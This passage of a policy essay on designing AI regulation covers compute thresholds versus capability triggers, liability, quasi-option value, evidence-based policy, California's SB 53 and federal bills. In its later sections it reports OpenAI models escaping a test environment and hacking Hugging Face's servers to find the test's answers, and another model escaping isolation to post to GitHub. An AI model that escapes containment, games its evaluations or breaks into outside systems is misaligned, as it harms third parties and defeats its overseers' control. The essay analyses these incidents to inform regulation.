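| **All misses** | **40** | **44** |
| **False alarms** | **180** | **90** |

If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the threshold is the cheaper rule when

*40M + 180F < 44M + 90F*,

which simplifies to *M > 22.5F*. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the trigger, and someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should choose the threshold. They can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the rule.

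The result depends heavily on how often the trigger activates too late. If a share *L* of correct activations come too late, the trigger fails on 0.2 + 0.8*L* of the dangerous models, which equals the threshold's 40 percent when *L* is 25 percent. Below that, the trigger is better whatever a miss costs. If half the activations came too late, the threshold would be better if a miss cost more than 4.5 times as much as a false alarm. The result also depends on how rare dangerous models are. If only one in 100 were dangerous, a miss would have to cost 247.5 times as much as a false alarm to justify the threshold, because nearly all the models it burdened would be harmless.

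Better forecasts would make the fixed threshold more accurate, but not necessarily better than the capability trigger. Suppose they let the drafters cut the threshold's misses to 30 percent and its false alarms to 15 percent. The threshold would then be better only if a miss did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a false alarm, so a legislator who thought a miss did twice as much harm would still prefer the trigger.

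The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on the duty. Filing a report might cost a developer $1 million, while a delayed release might cost $500 million. The cost of a miss is harder to estimate, since most of the dangerous models that a rule misses will probably never cause a disaster. If one in 1,000 of them caused $1 trillion of harm, the average miss would cost $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the cost of the report but only twice the cost of the delay. The same legislator could therefore sensibly want a compute threshold for reporting and a capability trigger for restrictions on release. Reports alone prevent few disasters, but even if they prevented only one in ten, the ratio for reporting would be 100, still well above 22.5.

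The example also leaves out the cost of testing. A trigger works only if somebody tests all 1,000 models. If each test cost 9 percent as much as a false alarm, the tests would cost as much as the trigger saves.

### How early a trigger has to activate

Lateness depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year. If safeguards take nine months, a trigger on that scale would have to activate

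*14 × 9/12 = 10.5 points*

below the dangerous level. If progress then doubled to 28 points a year, the same margin would last only 4.5 months, and the safeguards would be ready four and a half months too late. Infrequent testing makes this worse. A model could pass the trigger just after a test, so testing every three months would require another 3.5 points at the original rate of progress.

The index does not measure danger. A model could gain ten points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon, and nobody knows which score, if any, corresponds to a dangerous level. The arithmetic applies to any measure that rises over time, but a regulator would need one that tracks danger much more closely.

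A wider margin makes late activations less common but causes more false alarms. In the invented example, suppose it cut late activations from 30 to 10 percent and raised the share of harmless models burdened from 10 to 15 percent. The trigger would then miss 28 dangerous models and cause 135 false alarms, fewer of each than the threshold. Compared with the original trigger, it would avoid 16 misses but add 45 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm.

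The alternative is to shorten the lead time. If developers and governments did most of the work in advance and needed only three months to finish the safeguards, a margin of 3.5 points would be enough at the current pace. *Radical Optionality* recommends this kind of preparation because AI capabilities now advance in months. Preparation costs money even if the danger never comes, but it does less harm than a premature restriction on release.

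### Lawsuits and safety standards together

Governments can also leave some harms to the courts. In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, a regulator has to hold every firm to the same standard, but can set that standard lower if firms also face the threat of lawsuits.

In a hypothetical example, half of all firms could cause an accident that costs $100 million, and the other half could cause one that costs $400 million. A firm that spends *x* million dollars on care has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of causing an accident. Every firm could pay for the harm, but victims sue only half the time.

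| Policy | Care by a low-risk firm | Care by a high-risk firm | Average cost of care and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9.0m | $19.0m | $29.0m |
| Liability alone | $6.1m | $13.1m | $30.8m |
| Regulation alone | $14.8m | $14.8m | $30.6m |
| Both | $9.0m | $13.1m | $30.2m |

With regulation alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend $14.8 million. Once firms also face lawsuits, the regulator can lower it to $9 million, which is the right amount for the low-risk firms. The high-risk firms will still spend $13.1 million because they fear being sued.

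This works only if lawsuits are a serious threat. If victims sued one time in ten, a high-risk firm facing liability alone would spend $5.3 million. Lowering the standard would then do more harm than good, so the regulator should keep it at $14.8 million, and lawsuits would not lead firms to spend more.

Both cases occur in AI. Lawsuits are a serious threat to a company whose chatbot defames somebody, but after an AI-assisted epidemic, victims might never learn which model the attackers used. Shavell thinks existing law already follows roughly this pattern, and he considers it broadly rational. Courts deal with most ordinary accidents, while regulators directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

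Shavell also considers firms that misjudge their own risk. If they underestimate it, they take even less care than the weak threat of a lawsuit would otherwise lead them to take, and a regulator who knows better can correct the mistake. In AI, developers know more about their models, but a government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon.

### The cost of writing a rule in advance

Kaplow argues that a rule usually costs more to write than a standard because it takes more research. A standard such as "reasonable care" costs more each time people use it, because companies need legal advice to guess what it requires and courts must later decide. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often.

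Suppose a detailed rule for testing models costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100 models. About 15 models a year crossed the EU's threshold on Epoch AI's list, so at that pace a rule for those models would take almost seven years to become the cheaper option. But California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP began to miss leading models within a year of taking effect. On administrative cost alone, the case for standards is fairly good when the law covers few models and weakens as the number grows.

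Administrative cost is a small part of the problem if failing to catch a dangerous model could kill many people. People are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Courts can clarify a standard by deciding a series of cases, but here each case could involve an AI-assisted epidemic.

Kaplow also separates the timing of a law from its complexity. A speed limit is a simple rule, but lawmakers could write a complicated one that varied with the weather, the road and the driver's experience. Many of the errors people blame on fixed compute thresholds come from their simplicity, since they use one number as a proxy for danger. A capability trigger with a named test and pass mark is also a rule, though a more complex one, while a trigger that depends on "substantial" help is closer to a standard. The argument for triggers doesn't separate timing from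 complexity, so some evidence against compute thresholds supports using a better measure rather than waiting.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Economists can put a value on waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land that could not be restored afterwards. They used the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of leaving the land undeveloped until more was known.

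Suppose a company could clear a forest for an immediate $5 million profit. In later years the cleared land has an even chance of bringing in another $60 million or causing $40 million of damage. The average later gain is $10 million, so clearing now is worth $15 million. A company that expected to learn nothing by waiting would clear the forest at once, because waiting would be worth only the later $10 million.

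If the company will find out which outcome is true, it can wait and clear the forest only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth half of $60 million, or $30 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between this and $10 million, which is $20 million. An immediate profit of more than $20 million would still justify clearing the forest now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never thought irreversibility alone was a reason to refuse development.

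The clearest parallel in AI is publishing a model's weights, because the developer then can't withdraw the model if testers later find a problem.

Regulation can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policies may require investments with no other use, and gives fishing boats as an example of equipment that owners cannot easily convert. An AI company that built a specially secured data centre to comply with a rule would not recover all the money if the legislature repealed the rule. Dickinson similarly worries that statutes are hard to repeal. Quasi-option value can therefore favour delaying a law as well as a release, and a legislator has to consider which mistake would be harder to undo and what anyone would learn by waiting.

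Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann qualify that assumption, and their qualification is the main point of dispute in the economics of AI regulation. The assumption is often reasonable for environmental damage, since biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. But an oil company may have to drill to learn whether there is any oil. When people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead is stronger, though a few exploratory wells may be enough to find out.

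### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the first of these assumptions, that information comes with time, to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology.

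Their illustration starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After *t* years without one, Bayes' rule gives a remaining probability of

*0.2e^(−t/20) / (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8)*.

That is about 13 percent after 10 years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. The industries with the least potential for harm should adopt the new technology first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

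More surprisingly, if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows with the technology's capability and continues indefinitely in industries that cannot switch back. They discount the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71 today, if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or $500, if it improves by 3.8 percent. The benefits grow as well, but postponing them for a few years loses little of their value if they will be nearly as valuable later.

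The conclusion depends on the harms exceeding what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption in industries where the harm would be smaller. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse. The 40 years is not a recommendation for AI, because the illustration assumes that people learn only from the absence of disasters, and an experiment could teach them much more in a few months.

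Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A separate tax for each industry would correct this, but the government would need to know in detail how much harm each industry might do. A government without that knowledge could use what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk industries adopt freely and bars high-risk ones until the danger looks small enough. Officials would still need to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, so Hayek's objection applies, though less strongly than to the taxes.

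### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the best rate of adoption depends heavily on how people are assumed to learn about AI's harms. In his main model, people discover these harms only by using AI, and wider use makes a harm more likely to show up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using AI everywhere brings $2 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 30 percent chance that it also does $7 billion of harm in each. The expected harm is $2.1 billion per period, slightly more than the benefit, so people who could learn nothing more about the harm should not use AI at all.

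If they can reverse course, though, they should use it everywhere at once. They lose $0.1 billion on average in the first period but find out whether AI is harmful. With a 70 percent chance it is harmless and they carry on. If money in the second period counts for 90 percent as much, the plan is worth

*−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 2 = $1.16 billion*.

If they cannot reverse course, using AI everywhere would commit them to the harm in both periods. By Gans's formula, their best option is to use it at about 46 percent of full scale, which is worth only $0.2 billion.

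Now suppose a laboratory can catch 80 percent of harmful technologies during the first period, before anyone uses them. People should then wait for the result, and go ahead if it is clean. A clean result has a probability of 76 percent, but in 6 of those 76 cases the test has missed a real danger. Waiting is therefore worth

*0.9 × (0.76 × 2 − 0.06 × 7) = $0.99 billion*.

| How people learn | If they can reverse course | If they cannot |
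|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Use it everywhere: $1.16bn | Use it at 46% of full scale: $0.20bn |
| From a laboratory test | Wait: $0.99bn | Wait: $0.99bn |

Learning by use is slightly better than waiting for this test when people can reverse course, but the test is worth about five times as much when they cannot.

Regulators need to know which harms laboratory tests can find. Gans thinks misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. These harms depend on how millions of people respond. Students may lose motivation when AI can write their essays, for example, but over time they may also gain from personal tuition. Researchers can use written tests and laboratory trials to assess whether AI helps people make weapons before it is released.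 These tests are imperfect, but releasing the AI to find out would be too dangerous.

Learning by use also makes sense only when people can bear the harm they learn from. If the harm in the example were $1 trillion instead of $7 billion, using AI everywhere would lose an average of $298 billion in the first period, far more than it could earn in the second. Gans mainly considers harms with precedents in earlier information technology, such as automation and cybersecurity threats, and his argument is much stronger for those.

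People also have less reason to rush to find a harm if they can invest in protection that makes it less severe. Gans gives the example of a library of historical records with timestamps that nobody could alter, which would limit the damage from faked documents.

### Liability compared with bans

The ability to adjust to new information also affects which type of rule is best. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) compares four policies for two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Liability does at least as well as a tax on harmful technologies, and a tax does at least as well as a ban on using them. A ban on research does worst, because companies can keep using the harmful version but nobody can improve it.

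Liability comes first because companies that might have to pay take account of harms they only suspect. In the model, a government taxes or bans only technologies it already knows are harmful. Gans also finds that it can be right to put more research into a harmful technology if the benefits of a better version would outweigh the harm.

That result supports Dickinson's preference for the courts, but it holds only for moderate harms. Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of a single improvement, and says that the case for bans becomes stronger above that. He limits what companies can pay, but assumes that everyone who does harm is held liable, which in Shavell's terms means that the chance of a lawsuit is 100 percent. The assumptions about harm and liability are probably both wrong for a weapon that nobody can trace to a particular model.

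### The demand for evidence first

People can learn from the use of AI only if somebody records the harms, and this need for records is part of the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's AI bill SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for rules rooted in "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. More narrowly, Bommasani and 16 other researchers wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

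Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on what went wrong. Some dangers also leave no trace until they cause a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

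Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence with campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies to delay regulation. They note that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. The authors should have disclosed these ties, but the omission doesn't make their argument wrong. The historical comparison is one-sided, because it uses only cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also count the warnings that turned out to be false.

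Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason not to postpone process rules, because registering models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence.

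They defend compute thresholds on the same basis, much as Heim and Koessler defend an initial filter. In the terms of the first worked example, a false alarm does very little harm if it only leads to a duty to register a model, which favours a fixed threshold even if a miss does only moderate harm. Before using a threshold to restrict release, they would want a careful comparison of costs and benefits, and criteria that regulators can change.

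Documentation rules would also help with a weakness of relying on the courts. The threat of liability can discourage developers from recording what they know, and lawyers often advise companies not to write down possible dangers because a plaintiff could use the documents against them. Casper and colleagues would require developers to keep such records and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would give judges more evidence of what reasonable care involves.

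Critics may object that process rules are burdensome and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded officials to adopt them. The first reply does not apply to small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer staff. The second holds only if officials respond mainly to evidence, which Depp would dispute. Still, the fact that a legislature could later misuse information is a weak reason not to collect it.

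Newsom's record fits the distinction between process and substance. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a year later signed SB 53, which is mostly process regulation. A threshold below 10²⁶ FLOP would have required some paperwork from developers, and the state would have received evidence about the Claude models that the law does not now cover.

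## Rules that combine thresholds, tests and revision

One law can set both a compute threshold for reporting and a capability trigger for restrictions on release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in 2024 around the time he vetoed SB 1047, gave California similar advice before the state passed SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but necessary, and they want governments to be able to replace the metric a threshold uses as well as change its value.

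The right metric depends on the purpose of the rule. Of two models trained with the same amount of computation, one might have 500 million users asking for recipes and the other a few hundred biologists. A threshold based on the number of users would cover the first model and miss the second, which makes sense for a rule about misinformation but not for one about weapons. It would also apply only after release. Bommasani and colleagues see training computation as an easy-to-apply "initial filter" for deciding which developers deserve a closer look, followed by risk evaluations and evidence of real-world impact.

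### Filters followed by tests

Regulators can combine a threshold with tests in more than one way, and the results differ a lot. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous. The compute threshold missed 40 percent of the dangerous models and burdened 20 percent of the harmless ones, while the tests missed 20 percent and burdened 10 percent. Suppose that the two methods make their mistakes independently and that no tests come too late.

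| A rule restricts a model if | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exceeds the compute threshold | 40 | 180 | 0 |
| Tests find it dangerous | 20 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Both are true | 52 | 18 | 240 |
| Either is true | 8 | 252 | 760 |
| Both are true, with a much lower threshold | 28 | 45 | 540 |

Requiring both conditions nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more dangerous models than either method alone. Sixty dangerous models exceed the threshold, and the tests identify only 48 of them. In the last row, 90 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones exceed the lower threshold and are tested. That rule misses eight more dangerous models than testing every model, but it produces half as many false alarms and requires about half as many tests.

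Legislators should therefore set a filter well below the level they would choose for a threshold that alone decided which models to regulate. A filter can still work when the forecast of how much danger comes with a given amount of computation is poor, as long as the error leads to unnecessary tests and not to dangerous models going untested. Its main drawback is that developers whose models are above the filter have to wait for test results.

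The EU's AI Act has elements of both designs, since a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can contest its coverage and the European Commission can designate models below that level. The Commission may consider factors such as benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation can cover one that the threshold missed, but only if officials notice the model, and it leaves developers below the threshold less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

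### Numbers that officials can change

The Act also directs the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold was still 10²⁵ in October 2026.

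Not raising the threshold to 10²⁶ probably helped, because the higher threshold would have missed many efficient models in 2026. A power to revise the threshold protects against a bad original forecast only if the officials who use it make a better forecast.

California legislators have twice considered giving officials a similar power. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds by regulation. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a California Assembly analysis notes that only the legislature, not the agency, could change that amount.

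An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update its definitions by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The change gives developers more certainty, but updates are slow. The first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, and an ordinary California statute passed that year would take effect in January 2028. If training efficiency triples in the meantime, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start of 2027 will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ by the time the new definition applies.

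A formula would be quicker and would leave officials no discretion. SB 1047 adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year, and a law could similarly divide its compute threshold by three each year. That formula would rest on a forecast that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency instead improved fivefold a year, an ability that initially took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4 × 10²⁴ after two years, while the formula would have lowered the threshold only to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The threshold would be almost three times too high, compared with 25 times if it had never been changed.

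### Expiry dates

Under most revision powers, an outdated number stays in force if nobody acts, whereas a rule with an expiry date lapses. This addresses Dickinson's worry that mistaken statutes last too long. It also protects against errors in almost any forecast, including the forecast that a rule would be needed. But a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse, and a company deciding whether to build a secured data centre would not know whether the duty would remain in force for the life of the facility.

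Legislators could reduce that drawback by letting only the numerical threshold expire. A threshold of 10²⁶ might fall to 10²⁵ after three years unless the legislature voted to keep it. Developers would know the default in advance, and people who wanted the higher threshold would have to argue for keeping it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each safety audit finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. A compute threshold could work the same way, lapsing when a model trained with less computation than the threshold matched the best models above it. If McCandlish's account of Anthropic's models is right, California's threshold would have lapsed in 2026 under this design. Somebody would have to decide when a model counted as a match, so this kind of expiry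 is faster but somewhat less certain.

### Revenue and spending

Thresholds based on company size protect small firms if the forecast of how many developers will cross a compute threshold is wrong. Legislative amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, and because it has little to do with how AI is built, better algorithms don't make the threshold obsolete.

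The drawback is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). The law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grew from $100 million to $5 billion in one year would not have the heavier duties until the next.

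A training-cost threshold is a worse basis for coverage than a computation threshold because it becomes outdated even faster. If each year a dollar buys 49 percent more computation and efficiency triples, the cost of training a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. An ability that costs $100 million today would cost $22 million in a year and $5 million in two. SB 1047's cost minimum would have exempted start-ups, as its supporters intended, but also large companies that had become efficient.

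### Definitions relative to the frontier

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that performs at least as well as the best AI of a year earlier, so the threshold moves as AI improves. They recommend a basic level of auditing for all such AI and, before long, a more demanding level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the more demanding level, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

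The definition doesn't require a forecast of computation, efficiency or the speed of progress. Suppose the best model scores 170 on some index today and the best model a year ago scored 156. Any model that scores at least 156 is within a year of the frontier. If progress speeds up, the cut-off rises faster without anyone amending the law.

However, a relative definition can stop covering a model that is still just as dangerous. If the best score rises by another 14 points, next year's cut-off will be 170, and a model that scores 160 will no longer be covered. If that model could help a novice make a weapon this year, it will probably still be able to next year. Relative definitions therefore suit audits and reporting, where the aim is to learn about the newest systems with a limited number of auditors. A restriction on a specific danger needs a capability trigger at a fixed level instead.

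Developers also lose certainty, since they cannot know before training how good their competitors' models will be when their own is ready.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only employees use. This would help in California, where SB 53 probably covers Anthropic as a company but not most of its recent models. A law that applied to every model from a large frontier developer would fix this without requiring a new forecast. It would still not cover a new competitor that had never crossed the compute threshold.

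### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether the definitions are simple to apply, whether people outside the company can verify the answer, and whether developers can tell as early as possible, preferably before training, if the law covers them. The department must also adopt any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes.

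The table applies the criteria to the designs above.

| Basis for coverage | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Training cost | Roughly | No, because prices vary | With difficulty |
| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model |
| Distance from the frontier | No | Depends on the measure | Yes, if scores are public |
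| Number of users | No | Yes | Roughly |

Computation and revenue best meet the criteria, so the criteria favour roughly the definitions California already has. But none of the criteria measures how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The statute says that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and according to McCandlish the present definition no longer does that. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would restore much of the coverage while keeping the advantages in the table, at least for a few years. Adding a capability test would probably work for longer, but developers would not know as early whether the law covered them.

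For its first review, the California Department of Technology accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, about six months before Anthropic disclosed how little computation its models had used. The department must assess recent evidence, so it can still consider the disclosure, but it has less than a month to do so.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The comment period also closed before the incident that has most affected the debate in California. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. A California Assembly analysis cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques. Hugging Face took several days to detect the intrusion.

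According to KQED, the day before OpenAI announced the intrusion, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from an isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and people disagree about why. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Mission Local points to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which covers cases outside an evaluation that involve, for example, death, physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

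Both explanations could be right, since the law requires a report only if the model is a frontier model and the event is serious enough. The state's explanation is easier to check, because it depends on the text of the statute and not on how much computation OpenAI used. If the definition of an incident excluded the intrusion, lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would not have brought it under the law, and changing only the threshold now could leave similar intrusions exempt.

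Defining an incident also means predicting what form early warnings will take. The drafters expected physical harm or deception, but the first major warning was a break-in committed to pass a test.

The state therefore learned little through its own law. OpenAI and outside investigators published the details, but the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

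### The November recommendations

In September Newsom ordered a separate review of the state's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, as well as AI agents that defeated companies' security. The Government Operations Agency carried out the review with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical systems for governing AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

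The agency published its recommendations on November 18. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and develop ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

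If standards applied to every AI company, a badly placed compute threshold would not exempt companies that should be covered. The standards would also apply to thousands of harmless companies, so the cost depends on how demanding they are. A duty to report serious incidents would cost most start-ups almost nothing, while independent testing at every stage could cost some of them more than the model itself.

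Independent testing also needs enough qualified testers. A mid-2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly). The law as passed requires companies only to explain how they use outside evaluators. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on a register of auditors. If the industry needs as long to grow as the earlier version assumed, California could require testing several years before it has enough testers.

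The power to order a shutdown requires no forecast of which models are dangerous, because officials use it after they see a problem. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and in July the OpenAI models were active for days before anyone at Hugging Face noticed. The state also can't shut down copies of a model whose weights the developer has published. Companies would have to accept that an official could stop a product on short notice, so the law would need to define an emergency.

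Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The Carnegie Endowment's assessment

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) assessed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment eight days before the state published its recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench bad policy, and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, the government checks their claims, and later laws can draw on what the government learns.

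This is close to Casper and colleagues' argument for process regulation. Lawmakers don't need to know which safeguards work, because the law doesn't prescribe any, but companies have a lot of discretion in the meantime.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say more should follow. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face intrusion supports their point about incidents. It was the most important event of SB 53's first year, yet the law, which was intended to produce evidence, did not require a report on it.

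They are not entirely independent judges, because Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, which first proposed the "trust but verify" approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, also helped write the new one before moving to Anthropic. Still, they are fairly open about what the law lacks.

The governor's recommendations go further than theirs. SB 53 lets companies decide what good practice is, while the November plan gives that decision to the state. This would help if companies' own standards are too weak. But it brings back the knowledge problem, because officials would have to know which standards reduce risk, and there has been less than a year to gather evidence under SB 53.

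### Three bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in when the duties begin.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The rule would need a clear definition of "advanced", because developers have to know beforehand whether they must apply. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

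The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could then presumably sue whether or not anyone had foreseen the intrusion. Liability works well in such a case because the victim knows who caused the harm and the developer can pay. Liability would be much less effective against a pandemic, as Shavell's model implies.

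Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it depends less on forecasts of which safeguards will work. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill includes a federal minimum for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but a federal definition of a frontier model could change California's definition, because the state's Department of Technology has to align its recommendations with federal law where it can.

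Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. The delay gives the government time to hire evaluators and companies time to prepare, but AI may change a great deal in that time. If the length of the software tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in 18 months. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold. Any test or threshold that Congress wrote into the bill today would have to remain useful throughout that period.

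### Limits on the speed of progress

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could make capability triggers more reliable. In the earlier example, a margin of 10.5 points left enough time to build safeguards only if the best score rose by no more than 14 points a year. If the government enforced a limit at that pace, the margin would be sufficient without a forecast of progress.

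The government would still need a measure of danger, and no existing index tracks it well. A limit on general capability would delay useful improvements in medicine or mathematics along with the dangerous ones, and it would not bind developers in other countries.

In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker proposed a related bill to set what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits" for AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can use for recursive self-improvement. The labs would file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

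Covering exactly five labs prevents the scope creep that Orrick warned of, because the number of covered companies never grows. But whether the law covers a company depends on how fast its competitors progress, and the sixth-fastest lab could be nearly as dangerous as the fifth. Adjusting the cap quarterly is much faster than California's yearly review, but officials must judge the right cap each time, and companies planning a data centre must guess what the cap will be when it opens.

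A cap on a share also lets the total grow. Under a 20 percent cap, a lab with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement. If it doubled its chips, it could use 200,000, so officials would have to halve the cap to keep the total at 100,000.
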